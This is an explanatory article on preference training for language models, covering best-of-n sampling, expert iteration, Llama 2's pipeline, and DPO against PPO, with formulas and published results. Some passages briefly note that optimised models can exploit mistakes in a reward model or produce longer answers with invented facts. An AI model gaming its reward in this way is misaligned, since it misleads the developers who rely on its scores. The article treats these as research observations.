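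A fair test would give two copies of one pretrained model the same demonstrations and rated responses, then train one with FeedME and the other with a reward model and PPO. OpenAI has not published such an experiment. Its published win rates for InstructGPT are for the PPO models, so they don't directly measure the models that customers were using.

### How researchers mistook text-davinci-002 for an RLHF model

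Most outside researchers assumed that the InstructGPT models on the API were the ones in the paper. One of them, under the pseudonym janus, studied text-davinci-002 and found that it gave particular outputs much higher probability than a base model would. When asked for a random number, it strongly favoured 97. Its text also tended to fall into the same few patterns, which janus called attractors. The resulting post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, originally had "due to RLHF" at the end of its title.

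The explanation was reasonable. Pretraining rewards a model for assigning realistic probabilities to everything that might come next, so a sharp rise in confidence suggests that something other than pretraining has changed the model. Reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate, because a KL penalty as weak as InstructGPT's lets the policy concentrate its probability on the responses that score highest.

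Several people janus considered credible then reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. After checking, janus found the footnote in OpenAI's announcement, published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, and apologised for helping to spread the mistake. A reader soon pointed to the description of FeedME in the model index.

The observations were still sound, but they now showed that supervised fine-tuning on highly rated responses could produce the same behaviour. This could happen as in the three-response example above, where two rounds of selection cut the entropy roughly in half without a reward model. If the responses that labellers rate 7 all resemble each other, training a model to imitate them will make it put more probability on that style.

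The later post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* defines mode collapse as a large increase in a model's confidence together with a fall in the entropy of its output. Based on early experiments and some theory, it reports more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and some cases where RLHF models had higher entropy than base models. A commenter had the opposite impression from reading the models' output, and ranked davinci as the most varied, followed by text-davinci-002 and then text-davinci-003. The two judgements may not conflict, because a model can have a fairly even distribution over the next word and still tell much the same story each time.

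Customers who credited RLHF with making text-davinci-002 so much easier to use than davinci were actually seeing the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and a newer pretrained model. RLHF could still have contributed to the collapse indirectly, if PPO models had written some of the responses used in FeedME training. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this without knowing which models wrote them.

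### The dispute over OpenAI's account

Some critics accused OpenAI of lying about its research. They pointed out that from January 2022 until the index appeared, a reader of its announcement would naturally conclude that customers were using models trained with RLHF. One critic challenged others to name anybody who had read it correctly during those months. The main text supports this complaint, because OpenAI said it trained the InstructGPT models in three stages, ending with PPO, and introduced the same models as the new default on its API.

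Statements by OpenAI's staff also encouraged the mistake. Schulman told Chauhan in 2022 that InstructGPT was the model people could try on OpenAI's website, then described its training with a reward model and reinforcement learning. He added that he had not been a core contributor to the project. Andresen's article also explains RLHF and then states that InstructGPT models were the API's default.

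OpenAI's defenders replied that it had never explicitly claimed that text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper. The footnote on the announcement page disclosed a different method, and individual researchers corrected the error when it came up. One defender still accepted that the mistake was easy to make and that OpenAI as an organisation had done little to clear it up.

OpenAI had no need to write the footnote, which is good evidence that it did not plan to conceal the difference completely. But "slightly different" is a poor description of a method that leaves out the reward model and the reinforcement learning, the main subject of the announcement. The charge that OpenAI's account was misleading is therefore better supported than the charge that it lied, which would require evidence of what its writers intended.

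## Fine-tuning on the outputs a reward model ranks highest

FeedME relies on people to pick the responses a model should imitate. A reward model can pick them instead, and it can score far more responses than labellers could read. Developers can show its top choice to the user or train the next model on the responses it picks.

### Choosing the best of several responses

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring response. If four responses score 0.3, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.8, the user sees the second. The model's parameters don't change, so there is no training run that could diverge.

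The method uses only the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves this order leaves the result unchanged, as Stiennon and colleagues point out. Doubling all the scores would push a PPO policy further from the reference model unless developers also doubled β, but best-of-n would choose the same responses. The scores also don't need a common zero across prompts, because the method only compares responses to the same prompt.

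Selecting the highest-scoring of n responses leaves the model unchanged but gives users responses from a different distribution, whose distance from the original can be calculated. Let u be the share of the model's responses to a prompt that score below a particular response. That response is selected if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. It could be any of the n draws, so selection multiplies its probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. With n at 4, a response that scores higher than 90% of the others becomes about 2.9 times as likely, and one that scores higher than half of them becomes half as likely.

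The KL divergence is the average of ln(n × uⁿ⁻¹) over the winning responses. The average of ln u over the winners is −1/n, which gives the formula that Stiennon and colleagues use:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n of 4, 16 and 64, this is 0.64, 1.84 and 3.17 nats.

The formula is exact if two draws never tie in reward. A language model can write the same response twice, and the copies tie, so for a real model the formula gives an upper limit on the KL divergence. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, best-of-4 returns the better one 15 times out of 16, so the KL divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. For long responses the difference is negligible because the model almost never writes the same text twice.

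Best-of-n also can't make any response more than n times as likely as before. With n = 64, the log ratio for a single response is at most 4.16 nats. PPO has no such limit, and the log ratio in the earlier PPO example was 15 nats.

### Why the gains shrink and the cost doesn't

If a model has written n responses and writes one more, the new one has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best, because each response is equally likely to be. The second response is an improvement half the time and the 65th one time in 65, but the 65th takes as much computing to write and score as the second.

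The table shows the chosen response's average score, in standard deviations above the average of all responses, if the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average score of the chosen response | Responses to write and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 4 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 16 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.25 | 1,024 |

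Going from 4 responses to 16 adds 0.74 standard deviations for 12 more responses. Going from 64 to 1,024 adds 0.91 for 960 more.

Best-of-n wastes computation but raises the score a lot for its KL divergence. If scores are normally distributed, the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty implies that a divergence of K nats can raise the average score by at most √(2K) standard deviations. At the divergences for n of 4, 16 and 64, these bounds are 1.13, 1.92 and 2.52, and best-of-n reaches 91% to 93% of them. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, cite work showing that, under some assumptions, best-of-n and that best possible policy become equivalent in the limit.

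All these gains are in the reward model's score. People will judge the chosen response better only to the extent that the model's scores match their preferences.

### From sampling to training

A product that uses best-of-16 has to generate 16 responses to every request. Developers can avoid this with a four-step procedure that trains the model to write the kind of response the reward model would rank highest.

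1. Draw n responses from the current model for each prompt in a training set.
2. Score them with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model on the kept responses, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
4. Return to step 1 with the new model.

One pass through the first three steps is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and repeating them in rounds is called expert iteration. With 20,000 prompts and n = 16 responses per prompt, a round requires 320,000 responses, but the finished model needs to write only one response to each request.

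Repeating the process could reduce the number of responses needed per prompt. If fine-tuning copied the winning responses perfectly, each response drawn in the second round would be equivalent to the best of n from the first. Two rounds of best-of-4 would therefore produce the same distribution as one round of best-of-16, using eight responses per prompt instead of 16. Three rounds would match best-of-64 with 12 responses.

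In practice, the fine-tuned model imitates this selection imperfectly, because it is trained on only one winning response per prompt and has to generalise to prompts outside the training set. As in FeedME, it also learns nothing from the losing responses. If the reward model has a mistaken preference, every round selects for it again.

### Two early comparisons at OpenAI

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n mainly to test their reward models. They drew up to 2,048 summaries for each post from their 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, then selected the best according to each of three reward models and according to ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. As n grew, the summaries selected by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level of human preference, than those selected by the reward models.

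The researchers then compared best-of-n with PPO. When the two methods reached the same average reward, labellers judged the summaries to be of similar quality, but PPO had moved further from the supervised model in KL divergence. The paper does not give the figures behind this finding, but it is plausible because best-of-n reaches a given reward with close to the minimum KL divergence, at least when scores are normally distributed. The finding suggests that part of PPO's movement did not raise the reward, and that this did little harm to the summaries at the levels tested.

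*WebGPT* compared PPO and best-of-n on a harder task. A version of GPT-3 answered questions by searching the web, quoting from pages and then writing an answer with references. OpenAI first fine-tuned it on demonstrations of people doing this, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons and optimised against it with both methods.

| 175-billion-parameter model | How often people preferred it to the supervised model |
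|---|---|
| Supervised model with best-of-64 | 68% |
| Supervised model trained further with PPO | 58% |

Applying best-of-n to the PPO model brought little benefit over best-of-n alone, so the researchers left reinforcement learning out of their main models. People preferred the best-of-64 model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that feedback was essential, because they would not expect a model that only imitates demonstrations to beat them more than half the time. They add that such a model might still do so by being less erratic than the people it copies.

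They suggest several reasons why best-of-n did better than PPO:

- Best-of-64 uses much more computing for each answer.
- Web searches are unpredictable, so a model that tries 64 times can visit many more pages, and the reward model can judge afterwards which search turned out well.
- Most of the reward model's training data came from supervised and best-of-n models, so its scores may have been more reliable for their answers than for those of a PPO model.
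- PPO has settings that need tuning, and best-of-n does not.

Combining PPO with best-of-n added little because PPO makes a model's responses less varied, which leaves best-of-n with less to choose from, and because both methods exploit the same mistakes in the reward model.

The 68% and 58% are hard to compare as measures of the two methods because the PPO model wrote one answer and the other model wrote 64. The runs' stopping points fit the pattern in the summarisation work. The largest PPO run stopped at a KL divergence of about 12 nats from the supervised model, nearly four times the 3.17 nats of best-of-64, and people liked its answers less.

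The supervised model closed much of its original gap with the PPO model once the researchers had carefully tuned its training length and sampling settings. Claims that a method adds a great deal to supervised fine-tuning therefore depend on how carefully the supervised model was tuned.

With best-of-n, a developer can use the same amount of computing to sample more responses from a small model or fewer from a large one. The researchers found that a moderate amount of sampling was generally worthwhile at a given computing budget. Their efficient combinations were best-of-4 for a model with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 for 13 billion and best-of-64 for 175 billion.

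### A wider comparison with simulated and human judges

OpenAI compared methods on summaries and web research. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared more methods, using general instructions. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on 10,000 demonstrations, then collected comparisons of its responses to another 10,000 instructions. Methods that needed more prompts could use a further 20,000 unlabelled instructions.

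The researchers ran the experiment in two versions. In one, language models supplied the comparisons and judged the results. The 13 simulated annotators combined three OpenAI models with different prompts, and the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. In the other version, 16 crowdworkers who had passed a test of agreement with the researchers did both tasks, and labelling the training comparisons cost $3,000.

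Each finished model answered 805 instructions, and the judges compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003, OpenAI's PPO-trained instruct model. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. A dash means the researchers did not test the method with people because it had done badly in simulation.

| Method | Win rate, simulated feedback and judges | Win rate, human feedback and judges |
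|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration, one round | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred response in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Quark (training on the highest-scoring group of responses, with a KL penalty) | 35.6% | – |
| Training with a marker for preferred or rejected responses | 32.4% | – |

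PPO ranked first with both simulated and human judges, although its lead over best-of-n in simulation is within the margin of error. Best-of-n clearly beat the supervised model. Expert iteration, which fine-tunes the model on best-of-n outputs, kept only 5.2 of the 8.3 points gained in simulation and 1.4 of the 6.4 gained with human judges. Dubois and colleagues conclude that the benefit of best-of-n is not straightforward to obtain through training, which may explain why more complex algorithms such as PPO are useful.

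The comparison used only one round of expert iteration, so it doesn't test the repeated version that developers would probably use. Expert iteration also took more computing than PPO. Generating 16 responses to each of the 20,000 instructions took about four hours on a machine with eight A100 chips, and fine-tuning took up to another hour. PPO reached its best performance in less than two hours on the same machine.

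Fine-tuning on the preferred response in each pair is a weak version of FeedME, because the labeller only has to prefer that response to one other. It corresponds to best-of-2 sampling with a human judge, which moves the distribution by at most 0.19 nats if the judge always ranks responses in the same order. The result is therefore little evidence about FeedME itself, which kept only responses with the highest possible rating.

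The gains from sampling also ran out quickly in the experiment with human judges. Best-of-16 won 51% of comparisons, about the same as best-of-1,024, which used 64 times as many responses.

Answer length accounts for part of these results. The supervised model's answers averaged 278 characters, compared with 458 after expert iteration with n = 16, 565 with best-of-16 and 683 with PPO. Their win rates rose in the same order, and the crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time. The researchers noticed that the longer answers still contained invented facts, and they could not tell whether the training had improved anything more important than style.

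The two versions of the experiment ranked the methods and comparison models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean identical rankings), or 0.94 among only the models the researchers had trained themselves. Simulation is therefore a cheap way to choose between methods, but the PPO model trained on the noisy simulated labels was poor. It won 43% of comparisons judged by people, no better than supervised fine-tuning, while PPO with consistent labels from a single GPT-4 prompt won 50%.

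PPO's clear win over best-of-n with human judges is the opposite of the result on OpenAI's web-research task. The difference between the tasks may partly explain this, because a second attempt at a web search can find an entirely different page, while a second attempt at a simple instruction often differs only in wording.

### How Meta combined the two methods for Llama 2

Meta used rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a much larger scale for Llama 2-Chat in 2023. It trained five successive versions with human feedback, V1 to V5. Until V4 it used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning. After that it also ran PPO on the resulting model before sampling again.

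Meta distinguished rejection sampling from PPO by breadth and depth. Rejection sampling has more breadth because it explores several responses to each prompt, while PPO generates only one. PPO has more depth because it updates the policy before generating each new batch, whereas rejection sampling draws a whole dataset from one fixed model. Meta repeated rejection sampling in rounds, which it said made the difference smaller.

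The order also had a practical advantage, because Meta was receiving new comparisons every week and training better reward models on them. Selecting responses with the latest reward model and fine-tuning on them takes little setup, whereas a PPO run needs careful tuning each time. This may be why Meta left PPO until later, though Meta did not give this reason.

Meta generated responses for rejection sampling only with its largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. It fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected responses, which passed some of the largest model's abilities on to them. Best-of-n alone can't do this, because it can only pick the best of a small model's own responses.

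The early rounds caused some forgetting. Up to V3, Meta selected responses only from the previous version's samples, and V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best responses from all previous rounds to the training data. It reported a considerable improvement but published no figures. Some loss of this kind is to be expected if an ability has little effect on the reward model's scores, since each round keeps only the responses that score well.

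The best sampling temperature also changed, so Meta had to readjust it as training progressed. Temperature controls how readily a model chooses less probable tokens, and a higher setting gives more varied responses. After reinforcement learning, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 responses was 1.2 to 1.3, above the standard setting of 1. This higher temperature is consistent with the finding from OpenAI's web-research models that optimisation makes responses less varied.

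Meta used two reward models in the PPO stage, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was marked as likely to provoke an unsafe response or if the response's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta trained each language model for 200 to 400 iterations, with β at 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. An iteration on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, so its training took about 18 to 37 hours.

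Meta collected comparisons on each new version's responses before training the next, because a reward model can quickly become less accurate when responses change. It also checked its progress with a second, more general reward model trained on public data. Meta had not seen the two reward models' scores diverge, and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason.

In a human evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, the largest Llama 2-Chat model beat ChatGPT 36% of the time and tied 31.5% of the time. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks. The model was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then rejection sampling, then PPO, so the result doesn't show how much each stage contributed.

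### Later versions of the method

Two methods from 2023 are versions of this loop. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) follows the four steps above closely. Reinforced self-training (ReST) generates one large batch of responses and fine-tunes on it several times, raising the minimum score at each pass, before it generates a new batch. This reduces the amount of generation, the most compute-intensive step. But using a single threshold for all prompts is risky, because scores aren't comparable between prompts.

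Other work tries to copy the best-of-n distribution more faithfully than supervised fine-tuning does. The probability that best-of-n returns a response can be calculated from the response's rank among the model's responses, so developers can train the policy towards that probability directly. Best-of-n distillation (BOND), from 2024, does this by minimising the Jeffreys divergence, which combines the KL divergences in both directions. One direction penalises the policy for rarely writing responses that best-of-n would choose, and supervised fine-tuning on the winners optimises only this part. The other penalises it for writing responses that best-of-n would seldom return, which discourages bad responses more directly.

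Bagirov and colleagues mention several methods related to BOND. One estimates the distribution of rewards under best-of-n and updates the policy to match it, and two others train on the worst response as well as the best. All of them aim to produce a model that needs to generate only one response per prompt.

Bagirov and colleagues instead assume that a product will draw many responses and choose among them, so the model should be good at producing one excellent response among many, even if its typical response is no better. They work on programming problems and use the share of tests a program passes as the reward, so they need no reward model.

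They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning can harm this ability. After they trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO, its chance of solving a competition problem in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but its chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. Training had made the model more confident and its programs less varied, so it almost never produced some correct solutions that it had occasionally found before.

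The method changes the reward for each response. The policy writes several responses, and the algorithm considers every group of k of them. To get a response's new reward, the algorithm adds up the best score in each group containing that response, then divides by the total number of groups. Suppose three programs pass 0%, 50% and 100% of the tests, and k is 2. The table shows their original and new rewards.

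| Program | Tests passed | Best score in each of its groups | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.50 |
| B | 50% | 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.50 |
| C | 100% | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.67 |

Program B now gets no more credit than program A, because including B in a group never produced a better result than including A. Training rewards the policy only for raising the best result, so it favours safe, mediocre programs less. The method also corrects for the responses in a batch coming from a slightly older policy.

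The researchers trained with eight responses per problem and tested the best of 128 on five sets of programming problems. The figures below are the average share of tests that the best program passed.

| Model | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | LiveBench | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.710 | 0.598 | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.619 |
| Best of the four alternative methods | 0.702 | 0.593 | 0.280 | 0.242 | 0.673 |
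| Bagirov and colleagues' method | 0.718 | 0.616 | 0.278 | 0.255 | 0.710 |

The new method did best on four of the five sets, though it improved on the starting model by less than one point on CodeContests. The four alternatives also aimed at best-of-n performance, but all of them scored below the starting model on CodeContests and LiveCodeBench. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of task, and the method needs a reward with many possible values. It is unclear how well it would work with a learned reward model, which may give its highest scores to responses that exploit its mistakes.

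### Where developers use selection now

Some large general models are still trained partly on selected outputs. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta again used a reward model to pick the best of several responses to each prompt for supervised fine-tuning, but followed this with DPO instead of PPO.

Best-of-n without training is most attractive where a program can check the result, as in coding. Tests are more reliable than a reward model, and developers can run the attempts in parallel, so the user waits little longer than for one response. Each request still takes n times as much computation, which is easier to justify for a difficult bug than for a casual question.

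Reward models can also select training data for methods that learn from losing responses. In the Arena experiment by Frick and colleagues, they chose the pairs for DPO.

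## Training on comparisons without a reward model

PPO and best-of-n both need a reward model, and fine-tuning on best-of-n winners does not train the model on the responses that lost. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on both responses in each comparison, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the DPO loss from the same objective that PPO maximises.

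### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under PPO's KL-penalised objective:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

As before, Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

This equation also proves that π* is the best policy. If we substitute it into the objective for one prompt, which is the average of r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) over the policy's responses, the ρ terms cancel and leave

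β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no policy can do better than π*.

Developers can't calculate π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Both scores contain the same β ln Z(x), so it cancels:

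r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β ln(π*(y_w|x) / ρ(y_w|x)) − β ln(π*(y_l|x) / ρ(y_l|x))

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ( β ln(π(y_w|x) / ρ(y_w|x)) − β ln(π(y_l|x) / ρ(y_l|x)) )

This is the loss for a reward model whose score is β times the log ratio between the policy and the reference model, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The loss has no separate KL penalty. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the reference model in the log ratios takes over that role.

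Suppose β is 0.1 and, compared with the reference model, training has raised the log probability of the preferred response by 2 nats and lowered that of the rejected response by 1. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The predicted probability that a labeller chooses the preferred response is therefore σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −ln 0.574 = 0.554. The table compares this pair with three other cases.

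| Case | Preferred response (nats) | Rejected response (nats) | Margin | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Preferred up, rejected down | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.554 |
| Both down | −2 | −5 | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.554 |
| Wide gap | +12 | −10 | 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.105 |

Each update raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by β times one minus the predicted probability, which gives 0.050 at the start, 0.043 for the worked pair and 0.010 for the wide gap. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

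DPO gives the same policy as the KL-penalised objective in the earlier example with two responses, where the best policy wrote response A 73% of the time. If people prefer A in 73% of comparisons and β is 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the log ratios differ by 1 nat, so the policy again writes A 73% of the time. The two methods agree here because the comparisons cover every possible response, whereas real datasets cover very few.

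### What DPO saves and what it gives up

DPO trains on existing text and needs only the policy and the reference model, whereas PPO generates new responses at every iteration and keeps four models in memory. Lambert points out that developers can run the reference model over the dataset once, store its log probabilities and unload the model, which halves the peak memory.

DPO also saves a lot of time. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that DPO took 10 hours on eight H100 chips for an 8-billion-parameter model and 19 hours on 64 chips for a 70-billion-parameter model. A review, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), puts the training cost of PPO at four to eight times that of DPO. DPO still needs some tuning. According to Lambert, developers took a while to discover that it works best with surprisingly low learning rates. In *OLMo* (2024), the learning rate for DPO was a quarter of the rate for supervised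 fine-tuning.

Unlike PPO, DPO gets no feedback on the responses the policy generates during training. Its comparisons describe responses that existed before training, often written by other models. As the policy changes, it may start to generate responses unlike any in the comparisons, and the loss doesn't depend directly on these new responses. PPO's reward model scores each new batch, so PPO can penalise a bad habit soon after it appears, provided the reward model gives it a low score. PPO can also learn from prompts that have no comparisons, which DPO can't do.

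Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give the example of a prompt with three possible responses. The reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. The data contain one comparison, in which A was preferred to B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the policy stops writing B, however it divides its probability between A and C. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss, although the data contain no judgement of C. PPO's KL penalty would rule this policy out, because the penalty is infinite for any policy that gives probability to a response the reference model never writes.

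A real language model gives every response some probability, and DPO training starts from the reference model, so an actual run might not end so badly. But Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. For one response that was missing from the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses unlikely.

### Why the preferred response can become less likely

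The third row of the earlier table has the same loss as the worked pair, although the preferred response has become less likely. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so it falls whenever the rejected response's log probability drops by more than the preferred response's. The probability removed from both goes to other responses, which may be better or worse than either.

This happens partly because the two responses tend to share words, facts and style. An update that makes the rejected response less likely also affects the preferred one, because the same parameters produce both.

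A second reason follows from the definition of KL divergence. If both responses were drawn from the reference model ρ, the expected log ratio of a response, log(π/ρ), is −KL(ρ ‖ π), which can't be positive. On average, the log-probability of preferred responses therefore can't rise by more than that of rejected responses falls. As the policy π moves further from the reference model, the expected log ratio decreases, and the average for preferred responses can become negative too. A model can avoid this limit on its training pairs only by memorising them.

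Lambert calls the effect preference displacement. He says its exact impact isn't well known, but that it may help explain why methods that train on fresh responses can beat DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta added a supervised fine-tuning term for the preferred response, which stops that response's probability from falling.

### Variants that answer particular faults

Like an ordinary reward model's loss, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, even if the label is doubtful. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead uses the squared error between the gap in log ratios and a fixed target, which is 5 nats when β is 0.1, so widening the gap past the target raises the loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO) assumes that a set share of labels is wrong. If that share is 10%, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of the labelled preference is 0.9.

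Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single responses marked good or bad, for example by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, instead of pairs. It raises the log ratio of good responses and lowers that of bad ones.

DPO sums log ratios over tokens, so a response's length affects the size of the total. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) uses the average log probability per token and requires the preferred response's average to exceed the rejected one's by a minimum margin. It also drops the reference model, which saves memory but removes the direct restraint on how far the policy can move. The length-normalised DPO used for Tülu 3 averages over tokens but keeps the reference model.

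Online DPO collects new comparisons during training instead of relying on a fixed dataset. The current policy writes pairs of responses, a reward model or a judging model compares them, and the policy trains on the result. This requires much of the computation that DPO avoids, but still no value model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that relying too heavily on the policy's own responses can make training unstable.

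Claims that one variant beats the others have not held up well across experiments. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* says that SimPO consistently does better than DPO. In the *Tulu 3* tests, however, the two SimPO runs scored 51.8 and 52.9, below both DPO at 55.2 and the model before any preference training at 55.7. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports that SimPO did slightly better than DPO on a set of difficult user requests, scoring 30.0% to DPO's 28.9%. The paper's own new variant scored 32.6%, and new methods usually beat existing ones in the papers that introduce them. Lambert considers the choice among these algorithms far less important than the starting model and the data.

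### The first comparisons with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier decided which of two continuations was more positive, so the researchers knew the true reward. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even outperformed a version of PPO that received the true reward.

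The second task was summarising Reddit posts, using the human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. When the same models summarised news articles, which they had not trained on, DPO's win rate against human-written summaries was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

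The third task, answering people's questions, was a weaker test because the researchers could not find a setting at which a publicly available PPO model beat a plain pretrained model. DPO matched or beat best-of-128, which they used instead as a rough substitute for PPO.

These experiments show that DPO can work very well on models of up to 6 billion parameters, but the comparison with PPO depends on how well the researchers had tuned PPO. Xu and colleagues later showed how much this tuning matters by training a model with 34 billion parameters to solve programming problems. With a batch size of 64, PPO lowered the model's success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. When they rescaled the advantages, used larger batches and let the reference model slowly follow the policy, the success rate reached 44.4%.

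### When PPO is well tuned

Xu and colleagues then compared tuned PPO with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, starting both from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and using the same comparisons. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and judged the rest ties. Excluding ties, PPO won about 58% of the time, the same rate at which human judges had preferred DPO in the original DPO paper.

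The same team used safety data to show how strongly DPO depends on a match between the data and the starting model. When they started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO made 55.4% of its responses safe, while PPO reached 99.5%. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from the dataset raised DPO's result to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. Four rounds of DPO on the model's own responses, labelled by a reward model, reached 99.9%. However, this model was much less helpful than the PPO model on the researchers' automatic measure.

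The largest gaps appeared on programming problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that the 34-billion-parameter model solved. The model had five attempts at each APPS problem. For each CodeContests problem, it wrote 1,000 programs and submitted ten that passed the public tests.

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
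| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO | – | – | – | 0.0 |
| DPO on the model's own programs | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

This comparison is weak evidence about learning from people's preferences, because PPO's reward came from running each program against tests. The researchers used the same kind of information for DPO, sorting programs into correct and incorrect ones by test results, yet training still made the model worse. On CodeContests, the DPO model wrote meaningless code and scored zero, which looks like a failed run and may not reflect what a better-tuned one could do.

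Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled experiment in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one copy of Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with DPO and another with PPO, using a reward model fitted to the same comparisons. The PPO prompts also came from that dataset, so PPO's only extra training material was the responses the model generated during training. The table gives average scores over six categories of test, including coding, truthfulness and safety. The starting model scored 56.8.

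| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average, a statistically significant difference. It did better at coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse at truthfulness (by 2.5). A 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the best PPO score to 62.8. When the comparison was repeated with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DPO scored 64.1 and PPO scored 64.9 or 65.8, depending on the size of the reward model. One PPO run with a different mixture of prompts scored only 58.9.

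The choice of data mattered much more. Across 14 datasets, the same model trained with DPO scored from 51.5 to 61.0. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites this work as showing that DPO can match PPO when the data are good. The table doesn't support this claim, because PPO's lead on the best dataset, UltraFeedback, was as large as on any other.

### Newer comparisons

During the development of Tülu 3, researchers again tested DPO and PPO on the same starting model and the same UltraFeedback comparisons. The starting model scored 55.7. Standard DPO scored 55.2, and two PPO runs scored 54.5 and 55.5. Six runs of length-normalised DPO, which differed only in settings, scored between 46.8 and 57.3. Length-normalised DPO had the best result, but it also had three times as many runs as PPO. The 10.5-point spread among its runs is far larger than the 1.8-point gap between the best DPO and PPO runs.

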